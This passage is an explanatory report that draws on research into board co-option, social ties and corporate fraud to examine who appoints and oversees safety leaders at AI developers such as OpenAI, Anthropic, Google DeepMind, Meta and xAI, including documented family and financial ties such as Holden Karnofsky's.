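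Other findings fit the idea that appointees make fraud safer for a chief executive. Khanna and colleagues report that the more of the leadership a chief executive had appointed, the longer fraud took to come to light and the less likely he was to lose his job once it did. The fraud also seemed to need less coordination, which they judged from the number of people charged. According to *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014), their summary of an earlier version of the paper, an independent audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts and the outside auditors, was the only standard safeguard that helped to offset the danger.

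None of this makes fraud likely at any particular company. Fraud cases make up 873 of the 17,797 yearly records in the sample, or about 5%. Even if appointments raised the rate by a fifth, most chief executives who chose their whole team would have no known fraud.

### Does it matter how the tie began?

Khanna and colleagues also measured whether the chief executive had previously studied or worked with his executives and directors, or belonged to the same social organisations. These ties had no statistically significant effect on fraud, and no clear effect on its detection, the chief executive's chance of keeping his job after a fraud, or the number of people charged.

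Their explanation is that a person who gets a senior post from a chief executive may feel loyal to him because of it, whereas someone who went to the same university has no such reason to. Former classmates and colleagues may even compete with one another. This fits the theory that a stranger whose career depends on the executive can be as compromised as a friend. But with only 309 cases, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of older ties.

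Other researchers have found that older ties do matter. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) examined the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, from 1996 to 2005. As signs of an informal tie, they checked whether each director shared a university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry with the chief executive. Under the conventional definition of independence, 87% of boards had a majority of independent directors, but only 62% did when directors also had to be socially independent of the chief executive.

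One example is Cardinal Health, a healthcare company whose board had 13 directors in 2000. Ten were independent in the conventional sense, but only five were also free of the social ties on the list. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university, and had given the chief executive's son a job at his own firm.

Chief executives earned about $3.3 million less a year where the board was independent in both senses, compared with average pay of $12.8 million. Where boards were independent only in the conventional sense, there was no significant difference in pay, and chief executives' pay and job security depended less on results. The extra pay was followed by worse operating performance, which makes it less convincing that chief executives were being fairly paid for running more complicated companies. Bonuses were also larger where chief executives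 had social ties to the audit committee.

The disagreement with Khanna and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. A director can approve a generous pay package for an old classmate without admitting to himself that he is favouring a friend, because the decision is legal and a matter of judgement. He may still refuse to help the same classmate conceal a fraud, which is a crime. Much safety work, such as deciding which of the testers' doubts to pass on to the board, resembles the pay decision more than the fraud.

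Hwang and Kim also found that the number of socially tied directors rises during a chief executive's time in office, which suggests that chief executives select people like themselves. Many of these directors would therefore also count as co-opted. If a chief executive recruits someone from his old university and she monitors him weakly, their shared background may have mattered only because it helped her get the seat.

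The type of older tie may also matter. *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud* (Kedia and Prabhala, 2010) examines enforcement actions by the US securities regulator between 2000 and 2006. It reports a significant relation between fraud and the chief executive's ties to the board. Ties from earlier jobs were associated with less fraud, while ties from education and non-business settings were associated with more.

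In a 2014 study of audit committees, the accounting researchers Liesbeth Bruynseels and Eddy Cardinaels similarly distinguished friendship networks, such as shared clubs and charities, from professional networks built through work or education. When committee members had friendship ties to the chief executive, companies bought less auditing and managed their reported earnings more, and auditors were less likely to report certain serious problems. Professional ties did not seem to reduce the quality of oversight.

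These studies suggest that a shared past employer is a weaker reason for concern than friendship or owing the chief executive one's job. Suppose a developer has two candidates to lead its model evaluations. One worked with the chief executive ten years ago, but the board found her through an open search and only the board can remove her. The other had never met him before joining, and he has promoted her twice over more experienced colleagues. A disclosure form about past relationships would flag only the first candidate, although the fraud study gives more reason to look closely at the second. If the chief executive had personally recruited the former colleague, she would have both kinds of tie.

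The evidence on school ties is less clear. Bruynseels and Cardinaels put education among the professional ties that did little harm, whereas the study that Kedia and Prabhala describe puts it among the ties associated with more fraud. None of these categories measures how close two people are. Two directors may have attended the same university 15 years apart and never met, while two former colleagues may have spent years in the same small team. When an executive takes a trusted group from one employer to the next, their bond is closer than a record of a shared employer can show.

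### When friendly boards did better

In 1999 the management scholar James Westphal published a survey of chief executives and outside directors that challenged the case for keeping the two groups socially independent. Boards gave more advice when directors were friends with the chief executive, and he found no sign that friendship reduced monitoring. A chief executive who trusts the directors may be more willing to ask for help, as the theory of friendly boards also predicts. But the survey relied on participants' accounts of their own behaviour, and directors who go easy on a friend may not realise it.

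A 2015 study of mergers by the economist Breno Schmidt found that social ties between a chief executive and the board can help or harm, depending on what the company needs from its directors. When such ties existed, the stock market responded better to acquisitions by companies with a particular need for advice, and worse to acquisitions by companies with a greater need for monitoring.

By contrast, Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate reported in 2012 that companies with more ties between the chief executive and directors made more acquisitions that destroyed value. They also found that powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors they had ties to, and that these ties reduced the company's value, especially where other checks were weak. The two merger studies are compatible if most companies with friendly boards need monitoring more than advice, but neither establishes how many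 do.

Some researchers have also found benefits from co-option itself. *The bright side of co-opted boards* associates co-opted directors, mainly the independent ones, with more innovation. It agrees with Coles and colleagues that these directors weaken the link between a chief executive's results and his pay and job security. But it sees this as an advantage, because new technology often fails at first and a manager who expects to lose his job after one bad year will avoid trying it. A review of the field, *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, likewise says that co-opted boards may be encouraging innovation or may be failing to protect shareholders from a chief executive to whom they feel loyal.

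In AI development, tolerance for failure is risky because people outside the company may suffer the consequences of a failed experiment. But it could sometimes help safety. Postponing a profitable launch to run more tests may hurt short-term results, and a chief executive with a loyal board is freer to do it if he wants to. A loyal board also gives him more freedom to be reckless, whereas a board committed to safety would resist recklessness but not caution.

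### Why it is hard to prove cause

The simplest worry is that a company's problems lead to friendly appointments, rather than the other way around. A chief executive who is already hiding fraud has a motive to appoint people who won't look for it. Independent-minded people may also decline to join a troubled company, leaving mostly the chief executive's friends willing to serve.

A third factor, past success, could also produce both. The bargaining theory of boards implies that success may win a chief executive more say over appointments, as well as higher pay and more patience after a bad year.

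Coles and colleagues compare each company with itself at different times, so lasting differences between companies, such as high pay in a competitive industry, cannot distort the result. But this does not help with things that change over time, such as a chief executive's growing reputation. To account for those, they needed something that changed the board for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's performance.

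Coles and colleagues used a change in stock exchange rules to study co-option, the appointment of directors under the sitting chief executive. In 2002 the two main US exchanges began to require that a majority of a listed company's directors be independent. Companies that fell short generally added new independent directors, so a reform designed to strengthen boards increased co-option. Coles and colleagues compared these companies with ones that already met the rule, to subtract the effect of other reforms from the same period.

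| What changed | When co-option rose by one standard deviation | In the test based on the 2002 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and dismissal | Almost two-thirds weaker | Also weaker, but the evidence is borderline |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | Also higher, with strong evidence |
| Link between his wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, but not statistically significant | Stronger, but not statistically significant |
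| Investment in physical assets | 3% higher | Also higher, but not statistically significant |

Only the result on pay has strong support in this stricter test. The estimated effect is more than three times as large as in the main comparison, so the test is better evidence that an effect exists than of its size. The test also assumes that the other reforms affected both groups of companies equally, which is questionable because the companies that broke the new rule started with less independent boards and may have had more to change.

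Khanna and colleagues used deaths as one source of unplanned change. When a director or executive dies, the chief executive can influence who fills the vacancy, and the timing is unrelated to whether he is planning a fraud. When a chief executive dies, his successor starts with a team he did not choose. Khanna and colleagues still found a relation between appointments and fraud when they relied on these deaths and on the remoteness of company headquarters. Remoteness is the weaker tool because it could affect fraud directly by making a company harder for investigators to watch.

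Fracassi and Tate also used directors' deaths and retirements to study company value. A sudden death provides stronger evidence than a retirement, because a director can choose to retire when she sees trouble coming. The cleanest test would assign monitors at random, but listed companies are unlikely to choose their directors that way. One experiment on who selects and pays auditors did use random assignment in part.

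All these methods also fail to separate directors the chief executive chose from those who merely joined during his tenure. Coles and colleagues count every director who joined after the chief executive as co-opted, including any he opposed. The 2002 rules made this problem worse because they also reduced his direct part in nominations. Including directors he didn't want would normally shrink the measured effect, so choosing a loyal director could matter more than these averages suggest. Long points out that the large accounting frauds in the fraud study's data began before the 2002 reforms of corporate accounting, so they may be less relevant to companies today.

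### From boardrooms to safety teams

The finding that carries over best to AI developers is that someone who owes a post to an executive may judge him more gently, even without a family or financial tie to him. The usual definition of independence does not cover this kind of debt. The same thing can happen outside accounting because it requires only a person with discretion and a reason to be grateful, and a safety officer may have both.

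The sizes of these effects cannot be applied to AI developers. The studies measured pay, dismissals, investment, company value and fraud, and none measured whether a monitor had assessed a technical risk correctly. A figure such as 20% more fraud cannot be converted into an estimate of how many dangerous test results an officer friendly to the chief executive would hide.

The effect may be smaller among technical staff. Colleagues can often repeat an evaluator's tests, whereas a director's decision on pay can't be checked in this way. A reputation for careless or slanted testing could also hurt evaluators in their research community. These protections work better for scores and logs than for matters of judgement.

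The effect may also be larger for evaluators, because an evaluator usually depends on the company for her career, while most outside directors have other work. She has no vote on whether the executive keeps his job, and he may have a great deal of influence over her prospects there. In this respect, her position is more like that of the executives in the fraud study than that of the directors, and probably even more like that of chief risk officers in banks.

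Accounting fraud and safety failures also differ in how people discover them. A company's accounts eventually have to match its cash, and investors, auditors and regulators all have reasons to look for a mismatch. A dangerous capability that nobody properly tested for may leave no such record. Researchers needed a complicated model to estimate hidden fraud at thousands of listed companies, and estimating hidden safety failures at a handful of AI developers would be much harder.

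The comparison between old and new directors also does not work well at a young company. Coles and colleagues could study independent directors who were there before the chief executive. Where a founder still runs the business, there may be none, since almost every director, manager and evaluator joined under the founder. Co-option by this measure is then close to 100% and cannot distinguish a loyal monitor from an independent one. It is more informative to know who proposed each appointment, who could have refused it and who can end it.

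## Who appoints safety leaders at AI developers, and to whom do they report?

At the largest AI developers, executives choose and manage the people who run day-to-day safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic also have oversight bodies above the executives that can intervene, and both bodies have gained power since 2024. But they act through boards of directors, which get most of their information about a model from the executives. At Anthropic, co-founders have also held the main safety post.

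In the usual corporate chain of command, the board selects and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage everyone else, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Unless a company makes a special rule, executives appoint the head of safety, set her pay, and can overrule or dismiss her. The board can overrule the executives, but only if it learns of the disagreement.

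### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with nine members. Four were directors: Bret Taylor (the board's chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (the chief executive). The other five were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Altman and his subordinates therefore held six of the nine seats. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and send recommendations to the full board, so it was closer to a working group than to a check on management.

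In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the employees who had served on the committee no longer had seats. OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were met.

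OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for the change. The committee now belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may observe the company board's meetings.

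A veto over a product is a considerable formal power, and few companies in any industry give one to a committee of outsiders. The separation is incomplete, however, because at the time of the reorganisation the committee's other members sat on both boards, and Altman kept his seat on the Foundation's board, to which the committee belongs.

Research on listed companies counts directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. By this measure, three of the four members in September 2024 were co-opted, since Altman became chief executive in 2019 and only D'Angelo had joined the board earlier, in 2018. The measure is crude, however. Altman was not on the board when it chose Seligman, and D'Angelo was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023.

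That dismissal is also the best-known test of whether formal powers work in practice at an AI developer. Fortune (2026) recounts that the non-profit board fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns, and that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it reversed its decision, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats. A committee that halted an important release today would be using a narrower power, which staff might find easier to accept, but it could face similar pressure.

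Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group below the board reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The chief executive can therefore choose his advisers, reject their advice, or let a persistent critic's term expire instead of dismissing them.

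### Safety moves under research at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Jackson Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, with an interim head of safety below her. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described the move as part of a larger leadership shake-up. The timing of Heidecke's departure does not show that he objected to the new structure.

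The Safety and Security Committee kept its powers, which do not depend on how OpenAI organizes its staff. But the committee relies on company leaders for its briefings, and the safety teams now report to the chief executive through one executive who is also responsible for research progress. If testers want more time and researchers want to move on, that executive hears both requests, and the committee may never learn of the disagreement.

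Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, argued for the integration in a memo to staff, according to PYMNTS, which cites Wired. There is a serious case for it. Much of what makes a model safe depends on decisions during training, such as which behaviour to reward and which data to leave out. A separate safety team may see the model only when it is nearly finished. By then the team can add filters or ask for a delay but can't change much about the model itself. Researchers may also take advice more readily from colleagues who share their work than from a department they meet only when it wants to stop something. Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards gives a similar reason to expect people to tell an insider more.

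In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) called the change the latest in a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, OpenAI also disbanded the team he led, which advised the company on its readiness for very advanced AI.

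The Superalignment team was already part of research, and Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Its lack of resources suggests that closeness to research does not guarantee them. The evidence is weak, though, because Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months before the team dissolved, and his influence in the company had presumably fallen.

Fama and Jensen's theory implies an objection in principle to putting the safety and development teams under one executive, because she would be approving her own work. She would also have deadlines to meet and limited computing power to allocate, and every additional week of testing would use up time and computing power.

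The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a form of research, so it makes sense for the people who do it to work alongside other researchers. Deciding whether the finished model is safe enough to release is a check on research. A developer could place the first group within its research teams and have the second report elsewhere, for instance to the board committee. The arguments for integration are much weaker for the second group, although it too needs early access to the model. Banks and other industries have more experience with whether a separate reporting line makes such people independent in practice.

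### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure that the company follows the policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then chief technology officer, held the post first. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer, would succeed him.

Under the version of the policy that took effect that month, when a model might be approaching a dangerous threshold, the chief executive and the officer together decided whether the evidence was good enough and whether the company could release the model. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also received staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, including anonymous ones, and had to tell the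 board about any that posed a material risk. Reports about the officer's own conduct were to go to one or more directors. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

Appointing a co-founder to lead safety has both advantages and drawbacks compared with hiring a compliance officer. A co-founder has more standing in the company than a recruit would, because staff already know him and he understands the technology. The chief executive also could not easily remove him, and so has little power to punish him for reporting bad news.

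But he also checks work that he helps to lead. McCandlish and Kaplan each combined the post with a senior technical job, so one person held both first-line and second-line roles in the three lines model. Each had also built the company with the chief executive whose decisions he was supposed to check. Someone without that history would be more independent of the chief executive, but would probably have less influence over him.

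Co-founders also have an unusually large financial interest. The revised prospectus lists about 242 million ordinary shares for Kaplan, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price of $83, his shares were worth about $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost him about $200 million on paper. A disaster could cost him far more. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal stake but does not remove it, since people also care about how much they can give.

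### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to change who chooses its directors. The trustees, five by design, have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares, Class T, with no right to profits. Under the original plan, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important board actions.

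Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that, with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of its board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes the announcement but answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

Anthropic's board selected the first trustees, and trustees have since elected their own successors. Over time this should weaken the link between the trust and the executives it indirectly oversees. But the public still has no say, and people who choose their successors tend to choose people like themselves.

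The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they exercise their authority through the directors they elect. If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the board would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. This could work well against a slow decline in the company's standards, but it is a clumsy way to stop a launch planned for the following week.

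It also depends on the trustees hearing about the problem. They have a right to advance notice of certain board actions, but executives may release a model without a board vote. The 2024 policy helped fill this gap by requiring executives to share their decisions with the trust. However, the requirement applied to decisions that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had already made, and the same two people supplied the reports.

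Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from the time of the October filing, the committee's members were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, so neither depends on its chief executive for his livelihood. Narasimhan also has useful experience from an industry where regulators require evidence of safety before a product goes on sale. But both men have other careers and neither is an AI researcher, so they need someone else to tell them whether a test was thorough.

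### The founders' voting share

Anthropic's move to the stock market gave its founders a separate source of control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, describes a single Class F share carrying 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of all directors except those the trust elects. A company formed by the seven co-founders holds the share, which carries no right to profits.

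Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, kept this structure. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), so their voting power far exceeds their financial share.

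Each founder who remains in the arrangement has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore decide a general shareholder vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair, have two votes between them and need two more for a majority. McCandlish and Kaplan also have one vote each, so a co-founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer is subordinate to the chief executive within the company but has an equal vote on the Class F share.

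Anthropic's prospectus also describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The label usually means that one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, and it exempts the company from some requirements on independent directors. KSL attributes Anthropic's status to the trust's power over the board rather than to the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic uses the exemption to place Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have to consist of independent directors.

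A nominating committee normally proposes candidates for the board, so its members influence who will oversee the company. An exemption that arises from the power of an independent trust has allowed an executive to help choose these directors, though the effect is limited because the trustees elect most of the board.

The founders' share may help safety because outside shareholders who want a faster release cannot outvote the founders. A chief executive who postpones a launch therefore need not fear that investors will vote him out. As with a loyal board, the same arrangement would also protect a chief executive who made a reckless decision.

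Whether the founders could also override the trust is less clear. The original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and Fortune reported in June 2026 that an investor supermajority could end it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), written after the October filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise. If he is right about the voting rules, the trust's independence depends on the consent of people who work for the company it oversees.

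The table compares the main posts and bodies at the two companies. The entries on directors' pay and on staff appointments, pay and dismissal follow the usual corporate chain of command.

| Post or body | Who appoints | Who sets pay | Who can dismiss | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's head of safety | Executives | Executives | Executives | The executive over research and safety, the chief executive, the board |
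| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, within the conditions agreed with the attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the board | The chief executive and the board | The chief executive and the board | The board; under the 2024 policy, the officer and the chief executive decided on releases together |
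| The majority of Anthropic's directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust, but only by replacing them |
| Anthropic's other directors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | The board | Shareholders, with the same votes | The board's majority |

In both companies, the special arrangements protect directors, while safety staff still depend largely on executives for their posts and pay.

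### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, internal councils such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) Google DeepMind wrote in April 2025 that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led this council. As at Anthropic, a founder with a senior scientific role has also been in charge of safety.

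Google could in principle act as an outside check on the leaders of its subsidiary Google DeepMind, but it also sells DeepMind's models. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence from Google, partly because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, so its executives can overrule the laboratory's safety leaders, either to delay a release or to speed one up.

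Mark Zuckerberg has final authority at Meta. He is chief executive and chair of the board, and he controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, which makes Meta a controlled company. No safety officer or director can keep a post for long against his wishes. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave release decisions to a leadership team, after a review by research and product staff and sometimes by specialists from other fields. The team could approve the model or ask for more tests or safeguards.

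xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It planned to make particular members of staff "risk owners", each responsible for reducing one of the risks that it had identified. This makes it easier to see who has failed if something goes wrong. But a person who is responsible for reducing a risk is also badly placed to judge whether she has reduced it enough, so risk owners do not replace an independent reviewer.

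### How twelve developers' published policies compare

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of such commitments. It assesses the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each developer a percentage score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons, so that other people can check the judgements. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

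Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, while a developer that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can copy governance from other industries, whereas some of the methods for analysing AI risks do not yet exist. The immaturity of the field is therefore a weaker excuse for poor governance than for poor risk analysis.

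Scores for independent oversight were especially low. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% because they mentioned a related role but didn't describe it in detail. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, documented no such post in their frameworks. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal audit, the third line in Schuett's scheme.

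Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a right of veto. Without knowing whose decision it was, an outsider can't tell whether an executive overruled a safety officer. They noted that most developers keep discretion over major steps, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "as appropriate".

These scores measure developers' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match what a company does. A company would score badly if its strict review process were unpublished, and would score well for a policy that its executives ignore. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and that scoring involves subjective judgement.

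The second limit matters more for conflicts of interest. Anthropic's 75% reflects how fully it describes a risk officer's post, not how independent that officer is. The description of the post's duties might be the same whether the company appointed a co-founder or an outsider whom only the board could dismiss.

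## Which ties between executives and safety staff are on record?

The clearest family tie on record is at Anthropic. In January 2025, the company hired Holden Karnofsky, the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other documented ties involve outside jobs, earlier careers and shares. The record of these cases contains no evidence of misconduct and doesn't show whether any tie changed a safety decision.

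| Person | Role | Tie | Who made the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Director of OpenAI, 2017 to 2021 | Engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher, and shared a house with him | OpenAI, as part of a grant from the funder that Karnofsky ran |
| Holden Karnofsky | Employee working on Anthropic's safety framework, from January 2025 | Husband of the president and brother-in-law of the chief executive | Anthropic, which did not name the person who decided |
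| Zico Kolter | Chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, from September 2024 | Co-founder of a company that tests AI models | OpenAI's board |
| Paul Christiano | Director of the OpenAI Foundation, from September 2026 | Adviser to the US government and former OpenAI researcher | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Dan Hendrycks | Safety adviser to xAI, from 2023 | Head of a safety non-profit and co-founder of the same testing company as Kolter | xAI |

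### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. As part of the deal, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work.

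Open Philanthropy's public page on the grant disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Karnofsky's board seat came with the funding, so OpenAI's executives did not simply choose a friendly monitor. But he was recommending a large grant to his housemates' employer, which he would then oversee. The ties probably had advantages too, because two researchers he trusted could explain technical work that an outside director might not have followed, much as the theory of friendly boards predicts.

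The ties described on the grant page in 2017 soon became closer. Daniela Amodei later joined OpenAI, and she and her brother both became vice presidents while Karnofsky was a director. He was overseeing a company where his wife and brother-in-law were senior managers, a much more severe conflict than the one on the grant page. It is not publicly known whether he stepped out of board discussions that concerned them. The Amodeis left in late 2020 to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky's time on the board ended in 2021.

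### Karnofsky's own account of his conflict

By early 2023 Karnofsky was turning from grantmaking to safety standards for AI companies. A reader asked him online how he would handle his conflicts of interest, and noted that Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017 to stop publishing most relationship disclosures. The reader worried that companies might write standards mainly to look responsible and avoid government regulation. Someone with a stake in those companies could deceive themselves into favouring weak standards.

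Karnofsky replied that his wife had pledged to give away 80% of her equity in Anthropic, though the pledge was not legally binding, and that she had made no such pledge for her equity in OpenAI. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the marriage if he was not sure everyone knew about it. He planned to discuss the conflict before taking any formal role, and thought he might end up only giving advice, with no formal powers, or leaving the field. He also pointed out that employees of AI companies have a more direct conflict than he did, and that excluding all of them from discussions of safety standards would be impractical.

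In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about his influence over grants, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being.

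One reader found the new job more worrying than the old one, because Karnofsky might now influence national policy. The reader guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten or so people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether he would consider selling the equity.

Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all of her equity. He said the decision was hers, the shares carried important voting rights, and selling them would make little difference to his conflict, since he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He called the conflict "significant" and said that it "isn't going away", and that readers would have to decide how much to discount his arguments. He added that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would reduce the equity's value if it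 had any effect.

Selling the shares would still help, because it would remove one of his two secondary interests, though he was right that the marriage would remain. Under the National Academies' test, the severity of a conflict also depends on how much the interest is worth, and the value of the shares has grown enormously. Anthropic's prospectus lists about 241 million shares for Daniela Amodei, according to Financial Express. At the offering price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion, including about $4 billion for the fifth not covered by her pledge.

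The point about voting rights has also weakened since the company went public, because a founder's vote on the Class F share does not depend on how many shares she owns.

### Anthropic hires its president's husband

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, but he updated his LinkedIn profile, and Fortune reported it on 13 February in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Anthropic confirmed the hire, and a spokesperson said that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on "safety planning ahead of highly advanced AI systems". His title was "member of technical staff" and he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer.

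The lack of an announcement is weak evidence of secrecy, because companies seldom announce hires below the top ranks. Still, this hire was unusual because, as Mathews and Goldman pointed out, three close family members now had influential roles at the company.

The argument for hiring Karnofsky is his expertise. Before his move to Carnegie, he had spent more than a year helping to design and promote the kind of policy Anthropic wanted him to work on. He had also directed a large funder of AI safety research and served on OpenAI's board for about four years. Few people had comparable experience in 2025, when the oldest of these policies was less than two years old.

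By the National Academies' reasoning, rare expertise can justify even a severe conflict, but only if the organisation needs the person in that particular role. Anthropic could have asked Karnofsky for advice while someone without a family tie led the drafting. In 2023, Karnofsky himself had mentioned the possibility of an advisory role without formal powers. In its statements to Fortune, Anthropic did not say whether it had considered this arrangement, who had decided to hire him, or whether his wife and brother-in-law had stayed out of the decision.

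Karnofsky reported to Kaplan and not to his wife, which is the usual minimum when relatives work at the same company. This gave him only limited distance from her, because Kaplan had co-founded the company with both Amodeis and, as Responsible Scaling Officer, shared decisions about releases with the chief executive. If Kaplan had been unhappy with Karnofsky's work, he would have had to criticise the husband of one close colleague and the brother-in-law of another.

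The same ties may have made Karnofsky more outspoken. An ordinary employee might hesitate to tell the chief executive that a safety plan was inadequate, but Karnofsky had known him for years and had less reason to fear for his job. His openness would be much more useful to the public if he disagreed with the Amodeis about safety than if he shared their view.

His role also differed from that of an evaluator or a framework officer. Anthropic described him as working on the policy, and did not suggest that he decided whether particular models were safe to release. Someone who drafts the rules can affect every later decision, so bias in drafting them could do more harm than bias in judging one test. But the rules are public, so critics can read them and object, which they can't do with an evaluator's private judgement that a test was thorough enough.

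### The 2026 rewrite of the policy

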